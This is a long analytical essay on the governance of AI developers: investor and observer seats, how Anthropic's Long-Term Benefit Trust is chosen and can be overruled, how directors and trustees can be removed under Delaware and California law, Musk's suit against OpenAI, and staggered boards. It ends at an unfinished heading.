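Razavi's seat gave Anthropic's investors a director with a full vote. According to loops, an earlier version of the charter also required either 61 per cent of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. A trust with three of five seats would have had only 60 per cent and needed another director's vote on those matters, whether or not the drafters chose the figure for that reason. On the later board of seven, four directors are only 57 per cent.

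Anthropic had removed this rule by September 2026. The investors' director kept a smaller protection, under which anti-dilution provisions took effect if the company issued certain kinds of stock without that director's approval. Investors also lost their reserved seat at the listing, because Founder LLC's majority decides the elections for every seat outside Class T. While the Class F share lasts, investors cannot elect a director without the founders, however much Class A stock they buy.

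After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft got only an observer on OpenAI's board, and chose Dee Templeton, one of its vice-presidents. A board observer can usually attend meetings, read the directors' papers and speak, but cannot vote and does not owe the company a director's duties. The directors can normally ask an observer to leave during sensitive discussions.

Microsoft's observer seat was a response to the complaint that OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The seat offered only partial protection against a repeat. If the old rule on written consent still applied, the directors could act without holding a meeting for an observer to attend. Microsoft also had influence without the seat, since its executives had discussed possible directors with Altman before they had an observer.

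Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after less than eight months. It told OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft also had a legal reason to leave, because competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining the two companies' relationship. Apple had reportedly been about to take a similar role, but OpenAI decided to have no investors or partners as observers and to meet with them regularly instead.

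A mission body, like an investor, can have an observer on a company's board. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's newest director, attends the board of OpenAI Group as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker reports. He hears the company's discussions without sharing responsibility for its decisions. He has a vote at the Foundation, which Microsoft did not, so what he hears can affect who sits on the Group's board.

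Mistral AI, a French developer that no mission body controls, gave a large investor a committee seat. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for a stake of about 11 per cent. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's strategic committee in a role ASML described as advisory. Investors with a stake that size can often negotiate for a board seat, but Dassen's position is closer to Microsoft's observer seat than to Razavi's directorship. Mistral may well listen to him even without a vote because of the size of ASML's stake.

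Google got even less from Anthropic, where in early 2025 it owned about 14 per cent of the company but had no votes, director or observer. This helped Google in one way, because it develops its own models and competition authorities treat a seat on a rival's board as a sign of influence. Google could still affect Anthropic as a supplier of computing power. In November 2026 Microsoft accepted similar terms when it bought Class N stock in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

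## Who chooses Anthropic's trustees, and who can overrule them?

Five trustees decide how the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) uses its power over Anthropic's board. Under the rules, other people have been able to overrule the trustees from the start, and the listing in November 2026 changed who can do so.

### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue a bad trustee. Morley and colleagues explain that it relies on section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, and that its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

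Section 3556 covers trusts whose purposes are not charitable. The LTBT probably needed it because profit is part of its purpose, and a charity cannot exist to look after stockholders' returns. The drawback is that the attorneys general who used their authority over charities to win conditions from OpenAI in 2025 probably have no similar authority over the LTBT.

The company and its large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust, but neither is well placed to do so. The company acts through its board, and the trustees elect most of that board. Stockholders have more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profit than for neglecting safety.

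Meta relies on the same statute for the trust behind its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews its decisions about what people may post. An amendment to the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) shows that the individual trustees can change the terms if Meta and a corporate trustee consent, so Meta can refuse a change but cannot make one alone. Anthropic had disclosed much less by 22 October 2026, four days before its registration statement. On that day, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the provisions of Anthropic's trust as undisclosed.

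### The trustees since 2023

The trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to improve the legal design with outside lawyers, who looked for ways to defeat it. The board then chose five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Anthropic said it had wanted people with thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits.

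| Trustee | Background on joining | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 | April 2024, for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
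| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of her term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of his term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court; president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | Still serving |
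| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics | Between January and October 2026 | Still serving |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Only Shah has served throughout. Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, has sat on the mission bodies of both companies.

The trust had all five trustees for its first few months and then not again until Stubbs joined. Nobody replaced Matheny for about a year and a half. From April 2024 to June 2025 the only trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, and in that time the trust put Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings on the company's board. The trust had three trustees again after Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson were leaving, until Bernanke joined. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a director during those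 periods.

The trustees may have been slow to make appointments, or found it hard to recruit eminent people for a part-time job with no stock. Nothing indicates that they had quarrelled over them, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### Annual terms, consultation and the bar on financial interests

The sitting trustees elect trustees to one-year terms, so a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year without being accused of misconduct. When there are only three trustees, two can decline to re-elect the third.

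The trustees' duty to consult the company about appointments seems to be more than a formality. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic published a statement quoting him on his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as with the trust. The trustees could still elect someone the chief executive opposed, but they might hesitate because a new trustee depends on the company for information.

No trustee may have a financial stake in the company. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee therefore gains nothing from a higher share price, unlike the co-founders and most of the people who might want to influence the trust. The rule does not cover friendships or shared professional circles, which can also make people reluctant to act against each other.

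### What the trustees do between appointments

Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI and its effects on society. Bernanke is also to help with the company's economic research. The announcements include no example of advice that changed a decision. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with building the trust and helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings.

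Outsiders can't easily tell how much the advice matters. A trustee who persuaded the chief executive to delay a model might leave no public trace, and would probably get a better hearing by keeping the advice private. The advisory role also has a drawback, because trustees will sometimes have to judge decisions they helped to shape.

Bilanz reports that the trust can also block important decisions. Anthropic's own descriptions mention only the trust's power to elect directors and its right to advance notice of certain major actions. Either the Wall Street Journal knew of provisions that Anthropic had not published, or it was treating the power to elect most of the board as a kind of veto.

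### Changing the trust before the listing

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. This route closed in November 2024. The limit presumably existed because the trustees would otherwise have been negotiating with directors they had chosen themselves. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe".

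In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on his site AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter and published the size of that supermajority in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter gave stockholders two ways to reach it, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Way to reach the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
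| All votes together | 75% | 85% |

Series A is the stock that the first outside investors bought in 2021. The group-by-group method gave the founders a veto, because nothing could pass without the votes of most of their shares. The other method didn't require any particular group's consent, so investors who gathered 85 per cent of the votes could in principle have overruled the founders and the trustees together.

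Only voting stock counted towards the 85 per cent. This partly answers a worry Stein-Perlman had raised a month earlier in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to supply most of a supermajority. Google, for example, had no votes in early 2025.

Amending the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five this meant four votes, including at least two from the three directors elected by the trust. If the same rule applied to the later board of seven, it meant six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors. The trustees could have replaced directors who wavered, so a hostile change to these provisions was close to impossible.

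The trust agreement was a weaker point. The charter gives power to whoever holds the Class T share, but the agreement determines who the trustees are and what they must do. If stockholders could rewrite the agreement, they might be able to install new trustees without changing the charter, or move the share to another holder, who would then have the same protections. Stein-Perlman thought that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the agreement, which he could not see. Morley and colleagues had written that one set of amendment rules covered the agreement, the charter and the main contracts, so the same 85 per cent threshold may have applied to all of them, though it isn't clear that the requirement for a directors' vote did.

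Stein-Perlman had also feared that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was a way to subvert it. He later reported that an independent person had told him such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's rules. He had not verified this, but it is plausible, because a trust without beneficiaries needs somebody who can take it to court.

### Founders and employees

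Since the listing, the founders' Class F share has outvoted all the other stockholders together, so investors can no longer pass even an ordinary resolution against the founders, let alone reach the 85 per cent needed for an override.

As Mowshowitz reads the registration statement, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees, who would vote through their Class E stock, join them. The founders would first have to agree among themselves on how to cast the Class F votes.

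Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, Anthropic's would not have to threaten to leave to get their way. If the trustees elected directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could ask the staff to vote against the trust itself. The founders would lose, even with their 50.1 per cent, if the staff sided with the trustees.

It is unclear which side the employees would take. They work for managers who answer to the founders, many of them presumably own ordinary stock, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023. But The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's employees want the company to slow the training of new models, so the trustees might have considerable support in a dispute about that. Over time the founders have an advantage, because managers decide whom to hire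 and so have some control over who votes.

Employees are in some ways a better choice than investors, because they know what the company is doing and some joined for its mission. But the trustees might want to stop the employees' work. The founders also have a large financial interest. At the listing price of $83, each co-founder's Class A shares and options, as Financial Express lists them, were worth about $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options.

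The founders may also have a smaller way to overrule the trustees. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told The Irish Times that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. His statement supports the account in which the seventh director needs the nominating committee's consent much more strongly than a single rewritten news story could. Fried thought the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

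That judgment seems a little mild. Before the listing, the trustees had to worry about a coalition of stockholders, in which the founders were one group among several. Now they have to worry mainly about the founders, who include the chief executive the trust is supposed to oversee.

The override will probably weaken as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. If overruling the trust requires the Class F votes, it will become impossible when those votes disappear, unless the charter passes the founders' role to someone else. Without an override, the trustees would answer to almost nobody except each other and the courts.

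Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock or the stock ceasing to exist. The company wrote in its registration statement that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard. Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder could elect directors who interpret their duties very differently.

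### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might never have to use their power to override the trust, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. Anthropic had also kept the thresholds secret, and since publishing them would have done it little harm, he suspected that the details were weak. He accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and he did not claim that it should have as much power as possible.

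Anthropic's defence was that the trust was an experiment. It said companies rarely get something like this right at the first attempt, and it was not ready to recommend the design to others. If the trustees turned out to be incompetent or worse, there had to be a way to remove them without their consent. The required supermajority would rise over time because the company would have learned more and the stakes would be higher. This is a good argument for having an override, but it does not justify keeping the terms private. It is also a weaker argument for the new override than for the old one, unless the founders and employees are the right people to decide that the experiment has failed.

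Fried made a stronger case for the override in a paper with Idan Reiter, a doctoral student at Harvard. Gioino (2026) described the paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, just as Anthropic was preparing to go public. The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by state pension funds followed, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months afterwards, though other factors presumably contributed.

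The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, and later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when they tried to remove Sam Altman for the sake of safety and lost their seats.

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried called this a constraint on the trustees, who "don't want to be thrown out" and would back off if investors really objected. Stein-Perlman had described almost the same effect as the reason to doubt the trust. Fried and Stein-Perlman agree about how the override works but disagree about whether trustees should be able to win against determined investors.

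The listing has weakened Fried's argument more than Stein-Perlman's. Fried wanted investors to be protected from trustees who destroy the company's value. Public investors now have that protection only if the founders and employees choose to act for them. A trustee who wants to restrain management is worse off depending on the tolerance of managers and staff than on that of scattered investors, some of whom might have agreed that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

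The trust still has some power. Its directors can act as soon as they take their seats, whereas the founders must agree among themselves and win over the employees before they can undo anything, all in public at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A chief executive would usually prefer to compromise. But the trustees would almost certainly lose a long fight against united founders and staff. The same was true of OpenAI's board in 2023, even though nobody had the legal power to overrule it, so deleting the override from Anthropic's rules would not by itself let the trustees win such a fight.

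The trustees have had no public dispute with the company, so the trust's record so far can't settle the question. Fried said that Anthropic's structure had not been tested and that it might take 10 or 15 years of success before anyone copied it.

After reading the charter, Stein-Perlman tentatively called its thresholds very reasonable and narrowed his requests to two. He wanted Anthropic to announce major changes to the trust promptly, and to publish the trust agreement or let a trusted outsider read it. The listing partly meets the first request, because a listed company has to report charter amendments within days.

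## Who can remove a director who fails the mission?

Removing one director or trustee is a smaller step than overruling Anthropic's trust, which would mean changing the rules for all five trustees. Depending on the organisation, the electors, the other directors, a court or a state attorney general may be able to remove someone. Electors usually need no reason. Courts generally require proof of dishonesty, disloyalty or serious neglect, so they may not remove a director whose honest bad judgment does the mission a lot of harm.

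### The electors

In a Delaware company, section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the shares that can vote for directors remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The section doesn't define cause, but courts take it to mean serious misconduct, which doesn't include a disagreement over policy. A director accused of such misconduct must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Electors who think a director cares too little about safety, but can't point to anything improper, therefore need the right to remove that director without cause.

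A company cannot easily make it harder for stockholders to remove directors. In 2017 the Court of Chancery struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required a supermajority of stockholders to remove a director (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause*, 2017). The main exception is a staggered board, where stockholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

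If the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Anthropic's founders therefore cannot use their general votes to remove the trust's directors without cause. A class with no right to elect its own director does not have this protection. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a private company whose charter gave no class its own seats. When some stockholders signed a document removing a director, it could take effect only if they held a majority of the whole company's votes.

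The class rule covers only removal *without* cause. By implication, the stockholders as a whole can remove a class's director *for* cause, so Anthropic's founders might be able to remove a trust-elected director who committed serious misconduct, unless the charter prevents it.

The same wording may limit the rule that lets OpenAI Group's stockholders remove some directors by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation's stock elects every director, so section 141(k), read literally, lets only the Foundation remove a director without cause. The two-thirds rule might then work only against directors who have done something wrong, which would largely answer Not For Private Gain's worry that investors could use it against directors who are too devoted to the mission. A court might instead decide that a charter can divide the removal power differently.

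### Fellow directors

Directors of a Delaware stock corporation cannot remove one another. The Court of Chancery repeated this rule in 2010 when it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

In 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as both chief executive and director. If the directors of OpenAI Group voted him out now, he would lose only his job as chief executive. He would stay on the Group's board until the Foundation removed him, and on the Foundation's board until a majority of that board voted to remove him. Anthropic's directors could likewise dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would remain a director unless the founders' company used its votes to remove him.

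Nonprofits are different because their directors often elect the board themselves. Delaware applies section 141 to nonprofits by substituting members for stockholders, so when the directors are the only members, as in the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, they can remove a colleague.

California law reaches the same result more directly. If a charity has no members, a majority of the directors then in office can remove a director without cause, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* explains. The blog advises against listing reasons in the minutes of such a vote, because they can lead to a lawsuit if the removed director disputes them. This is sensible legal advice, but it means outsiders may never learn whether a board removed a director for doing the job badly or for being inconvenient.

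California gives more protection to a director whom an outside person or body has designated. Unless the charity's own rules differ, the designator can remove that director without cause, and the other directors can do so only with the designator's written consent. It therefore matters whether outsiders choose a director or only recommend one. The Wikimedia Foundation's directors, for example, removed James Heilman in 2015 although Wikipedia's volunteer editors had voted for him.

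A Californian board can also declare a seat vacant on several grounds, none closely related to a director's commitment to the mission. It can do so if a court has convicted the director of a felony, found the director to be of unsound mind, or ruled that the director broke a legal duty to the charity. It can also do so if the director has missed too many meetings, but only if the bylaws already limited absences when that director was elected.

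Directors who want to get rid of a colleague can also wait for the next election. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero 2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court opinion, describes how this happened to Debra Turner at the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a charity whose five directors were also its only members, much as at OpenAI. After Prebys, the founder, died, his disinherited son threatened to contest his estate plan. The other four directors favoured a settlement, which eventually cost $15 million. Turner, who had been Prebys's partner, opposed it and sued them in May 2017 for breaching their duties.

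That November the four nominated and seconded one another for re-election. Nobody nominated Turner, so she lost her seat. The lower courts then dismissed her case because she was no longer a director. In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed them. It held that she needed to be a director only when she sued, because otherwise the accused directors could end a lawsuit by dropping the person who had brought it. After six years, the courts had decided that she could continue her case, but not whether the settlement was improper.

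Removal by fellow directors works best against a director who is isolated. A majority of the board can remove one director who neglects the mission, but it can also remove the only director who objects when the others neglect it.

### The courts

Courts become involved most readily when two sides disagree about who is on the board. Under Delaware Code's *§ 225. Contested election of directors* (2012), any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery whether an election or removal was valid. These cases move quickly. *Dalby v. Kastner*, in which a company's lawyers had joined one faction of the board in ousting a director, went to trial less than three months after the complaint. The court ruled the ouster invalid in August 2025, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in the Context of Company Counsel* (2025). California's *Corporations Code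 section 5617* provides a similar procedure for charities, under which a court should normally hear the dispute within five days.

Such a case settles only whether people followed the rules. It doesn't settle whether the director deserved to stay.

Under Section 225(c), which Counsel Stack reproduces, Delaware's courts can remove a director for misconduct only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, can then apply for removal. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company. In 2012, Shocking Technologies tried to have a director removed without an earlier judgment. The court seriously doubted that it had the authority to do so, and Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses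 Director Removal Statute* concluded that such a case would be very hard to win.

A case to remove a director for neglecting a public benefit would be harder still to win. Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue over its directors' duty to balance profit with the mission, but only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Many investors in Anthropic could meet the $2 million test. But when a court decides whether a director is personally liable, a failure to balance these interests does not count as disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter makes it so. A stockholder could therefore prove that a director neglected the mission and still not get the judgment of disloyalty that removal requires.

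California's rule for nonprofits makes removal easier. Under California Corporations Code section 5223, a court can remove a director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or discretion, or breach of the duties that directors owe the charity. It can also bar the director from re-election for a period. No earlier judgment is necessary. A single director or the attorney general can bring the case, as can 20 members, or twice as many members as the board has seats if that is fewer. If the nonprofit has no members, only a director or the attorney general can sue. Nonprofit Law Blog says that people rarely use the provision.

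A court probably could not use section 5223 to remove a director of the OpenAI Foundation, because the section was written for California nonprofit corporations and the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware.

The law on trustees is broader. Under section 3327 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a breach of trust, or if quarrels between trustees seriously impair the running of the trust. It can also remove a trustee who has done nothing wrong but is unfit, unwilling or unable to do the job properly. The court can act on its own initiative or at the request of a beneficiary, a fellow trustee or other office-holder, or the trust's creator.

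Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries, so a request for a court to remove a trustee would probably have to come from another trustee or from the company. A trustee who never read the papers or attended a meeting would risk removal. One who attended every meeting and always agreed with the chief executive would probably be safe, because the court would have to find the trustee unfit, and the availability of someone more independent would not be enough.

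### Who may bring a case

A person needs standing, the right to bring a particular case, before a court will consider whether a charity has betrayed its purpose. Ordinarily, a plaintiff must have suffered a harm that sets them apart from everyone else. Someone who believes that OpenAI has abandoned its duty to humanity has the same complaint as everyone else, so they would probably lack standing.

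Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court decided in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that a person with a "special interest" in the trust, such as a trustee, could also sue. The court reasoned that the attorney general couldn't do all the enforcement alone. It didn't let the general public sue, because it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

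California's statute now lets these parties sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity itself, its members, directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. A single director or officer can therefore go to court without the support of the rest of the board. The attorney general can also authorise someone else, called a relator, to sue. Users, campaigners and former employees can't sue under the statute without that authorisation.

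### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director and sued as a donor instead. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space. In March 2025, after Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in advance, Fortune (2025) reported that she expected the whole case to depend on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use them for a particular purpose.

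In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue on two grounds. He was the settlor, the person whose property created the alleged trust. He also had a special interest in it, because he had kept the right to advise on the gifts and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them. She relied partly on an earlier case in which a court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, after it did not appoint anyone qualified to a chair he had endowed in heart and chest surgery.

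OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any right to complain about how it used much of his money, because that money had come through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity, which legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's advice about where to give it. The judge disagreed, partly because so much charitable giving goes through intermediaries that OpenAI's rule would leave many trusts without a donor who could enforce them.

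OpenAI also argued that Musk had given the money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Musk replied that he had given it on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The evidence conflicted, so this question went to trial.

By the time the trial opened in April 2026, Musk had narrowed his case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit (Fortune, 2026). As an outsider, he had no vote to remove OpenAI's directors, but he asked the court, among other things, to remove Altman from the board, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

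On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years and he filed in August 2024, so his case failed if he knew or should have known of the alleged wrong before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Altman sent him the terms of its for-profit arm in August 2018. Musk said that the company had changed gradually and that he could not have seen the full extent until 2023.

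The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust, or whether one existed, because the verdict form required them to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that she saw substantial evidence for it. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, said he thought Musk would have won on the charitable trust claim if the jury had reached it (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the donations were too unspecific to create a trust (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

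Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal, and other claims, mainly about competition, were still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese lawyers' account that covers events up to August, reports that the judge had not granted this request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. The trial it describes, due in Texas in March 2027, is a separate competition case.

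The January ruling on standing helps other donors, although an appeals court could disagree with it. A donor still needs evidence of specific conditions and must sue promptly, which is difficult when a mission erodes slowly. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the pattern is obvious, the donor may have known about the first steps for years. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a case of this kind.

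Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, because he owned a rival AI company and OpenAI had rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026)). OpenAI called the lawsuit harassment. His motives help explain why the law is reluctant to let outsiders enforce a charity's purpose, though they don't settle whether he was right about the trust.

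### The attorney general

An attorney general does not need a special interest to sue, because the office represents the public. In California the attorney general can sue over a breach of charitable trust, ask a court to remove a director under section 5223, or join a case that someone else has brought. The threat of a suit can be enough to win concessions, as in 2025, when California and Delaware obtained their conditions from OpenAI without suing.

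According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the opinion in Turner's case cited more than 110,000 charities registered in California, with assets of over $850 billion. An attorney general can pursue only a few cases, so the board of a charity with no members can go unexamined for years.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, went much further than negotiation when she sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights organisation, in August 2020. The NRA's board was not strictly self-perpetuating, because some NRA members could vote for directors, but a nominating committee put forward most of the candidates. James accused Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for decades, and other executives of spending its money on themselves, including on private flights and luxury travel. She asked the court to dissolve the association.

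In 2022 the judge, Joel Cohen, refused to let New York's attorney general, Letitia James, seek to dissolve the NRA, which he considered out of proportion to the alleged wrongs. Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's chief executive, announced his resignation days before the trial in January 2024. The jury found that he and the former treasurer, Wilson Phillips, had breached their duties, and that LaPierre should repay about $4.4 million and Phillips $2 million. Cohen later barred LaPierre from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor.

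James won money and kept the NRA's former leader out, but did not replace its board. Members who disliked the old leadership could vote for its critics, some of whom won seats in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has no such voters. The case also took four years. James had called the NRA a terrorist organisation while running for office, so the association could plausibly call the case political. An attorney general who disliked an AI company might face the same charge.

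Her evidence was mostly bills. A director who approved a dangerous model after an honest but careless discussion would leave no evidence that easy to show a jury, so the electors would probably have to deal with the failure.

### Who can remove whom

| Office | Who can remove the holder without proving misconduct | Who else may have a route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation director | A majority of the Foundation's directors, if the bylaws filed in 2017 still apply | An attorney general or a fellow director, through a court |
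| OpenAI Group director | The Foundation | Two-thirds of the stockholders' votes, for up to a third of the board in a year; the Court of Chancery, after a conviction or a judgment of disloyalty |
| OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI Group's board, reportedly by two-thirds of the non-employee directors | The Foundation, by first replacing Group directors |
| Anthropic director elected by the trust | The trust, although one seat may also need the nominating committee's consent | Perhaps the stockholders as a whole, for cause; the Court of Chancery, as above |
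| Anthropic's other directors | The founders' company, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | The Court of Chancery, as above |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic's board | The trust, by first replacing its directors |
| Trustee of Anthropic's trust | The other trustees, by not re-electing the trustee when a one-year term ends, under the 2023 rules | The Court of Chancery, for breach of trust or unfitness; the founders and employees together, by changing the trust |

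## Do staggered terms protect mission directors or entrench them?

Even a director whom no court would remove can lose the seat when the term ends, because the electors need no reason to choose someone else. A staggered board, also called a classified board, splits the directors into groups whose terms end in different years. Only some seats come up at each annual meeting, so the electors wait longer for the chance to replace a given director. Anthropic plans to adopt such a board after most of its founders have left.

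Companies usually say that staggered terms keep experienced people on the board and let directors take a long view. Critics say they entrench directors, letting them keep their seats however badly they perform. Both sides have a point, since the delay in replacing directors protects conscientious and useless ones alike.

### Two elections instead of one

Delaware law allows a company to divide its directors into up to three groups with staggered terms. Suppose a company has seven directors in groups of two, two and three, each group serves for three years, and the stockholders meet every May. An outsider who wants to control the board needs four seats.

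| Annual meeting | Seats up for election | Outsider's total after winning all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 2 of 7 |
| Second | 2 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 3 | 7 of 7 |

The largest group has three of the seven seats, so an outsider cannot win a majority in a single election. Any two groups have at least four seats between them, so winning two elections in a row is always enough. This takes about a year if the outsider arrives just before an annual meeting, and nearly two if they arrive just after one. If all seven directors stood for election every year, an outsider could win a majority at one meeting.

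A buyer might try to skip the elections by offering the stockholders cash for their shares. A poison pill prevents this. If anyone buys more than a set part of the company, often 15 per cent, all the other stockholders can buy new shares at a steep discount, which reduces the buyer's percentage stake and its value. The board can cancel the pill, so the buyer has to persuade the directors or replace them.

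A staggered board doesn't slow anyone down if stockholders can remove directors without cause. The outsider could win one vote, remove the other five directors the same day and fill their seats. Delaware law prevents this by default, because it lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause.

Staggered terms also protect directors only if an outsider can't enlarge the board. If stockholders could add four seats to a seven-member board and fill them at once, an outsider who won those four and the two seats already up for election would hold six of eleven. Companies usually prevent this by letting only the directors change the board's size and fill new seats.

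Staggered terms do very little where one elector can dismiss directors at will. A foundation that elects all seven members of a board and can remove them without cause could replace them all at once, whatever their terms. Staggering would still make some difference, because the foundation would have to dismiss a director openly mid-term when it might have preferred to let the term expire quietly.

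The OpenAI Foundation has such a power over OpenAI Group. The Group's other stockholders can remove only a third of the directors in any twelve months, which is much more like a staggered board. On a board of nine, they would need two rounds to remove five, and the Foundation would name the replacements each time.

### Airgas

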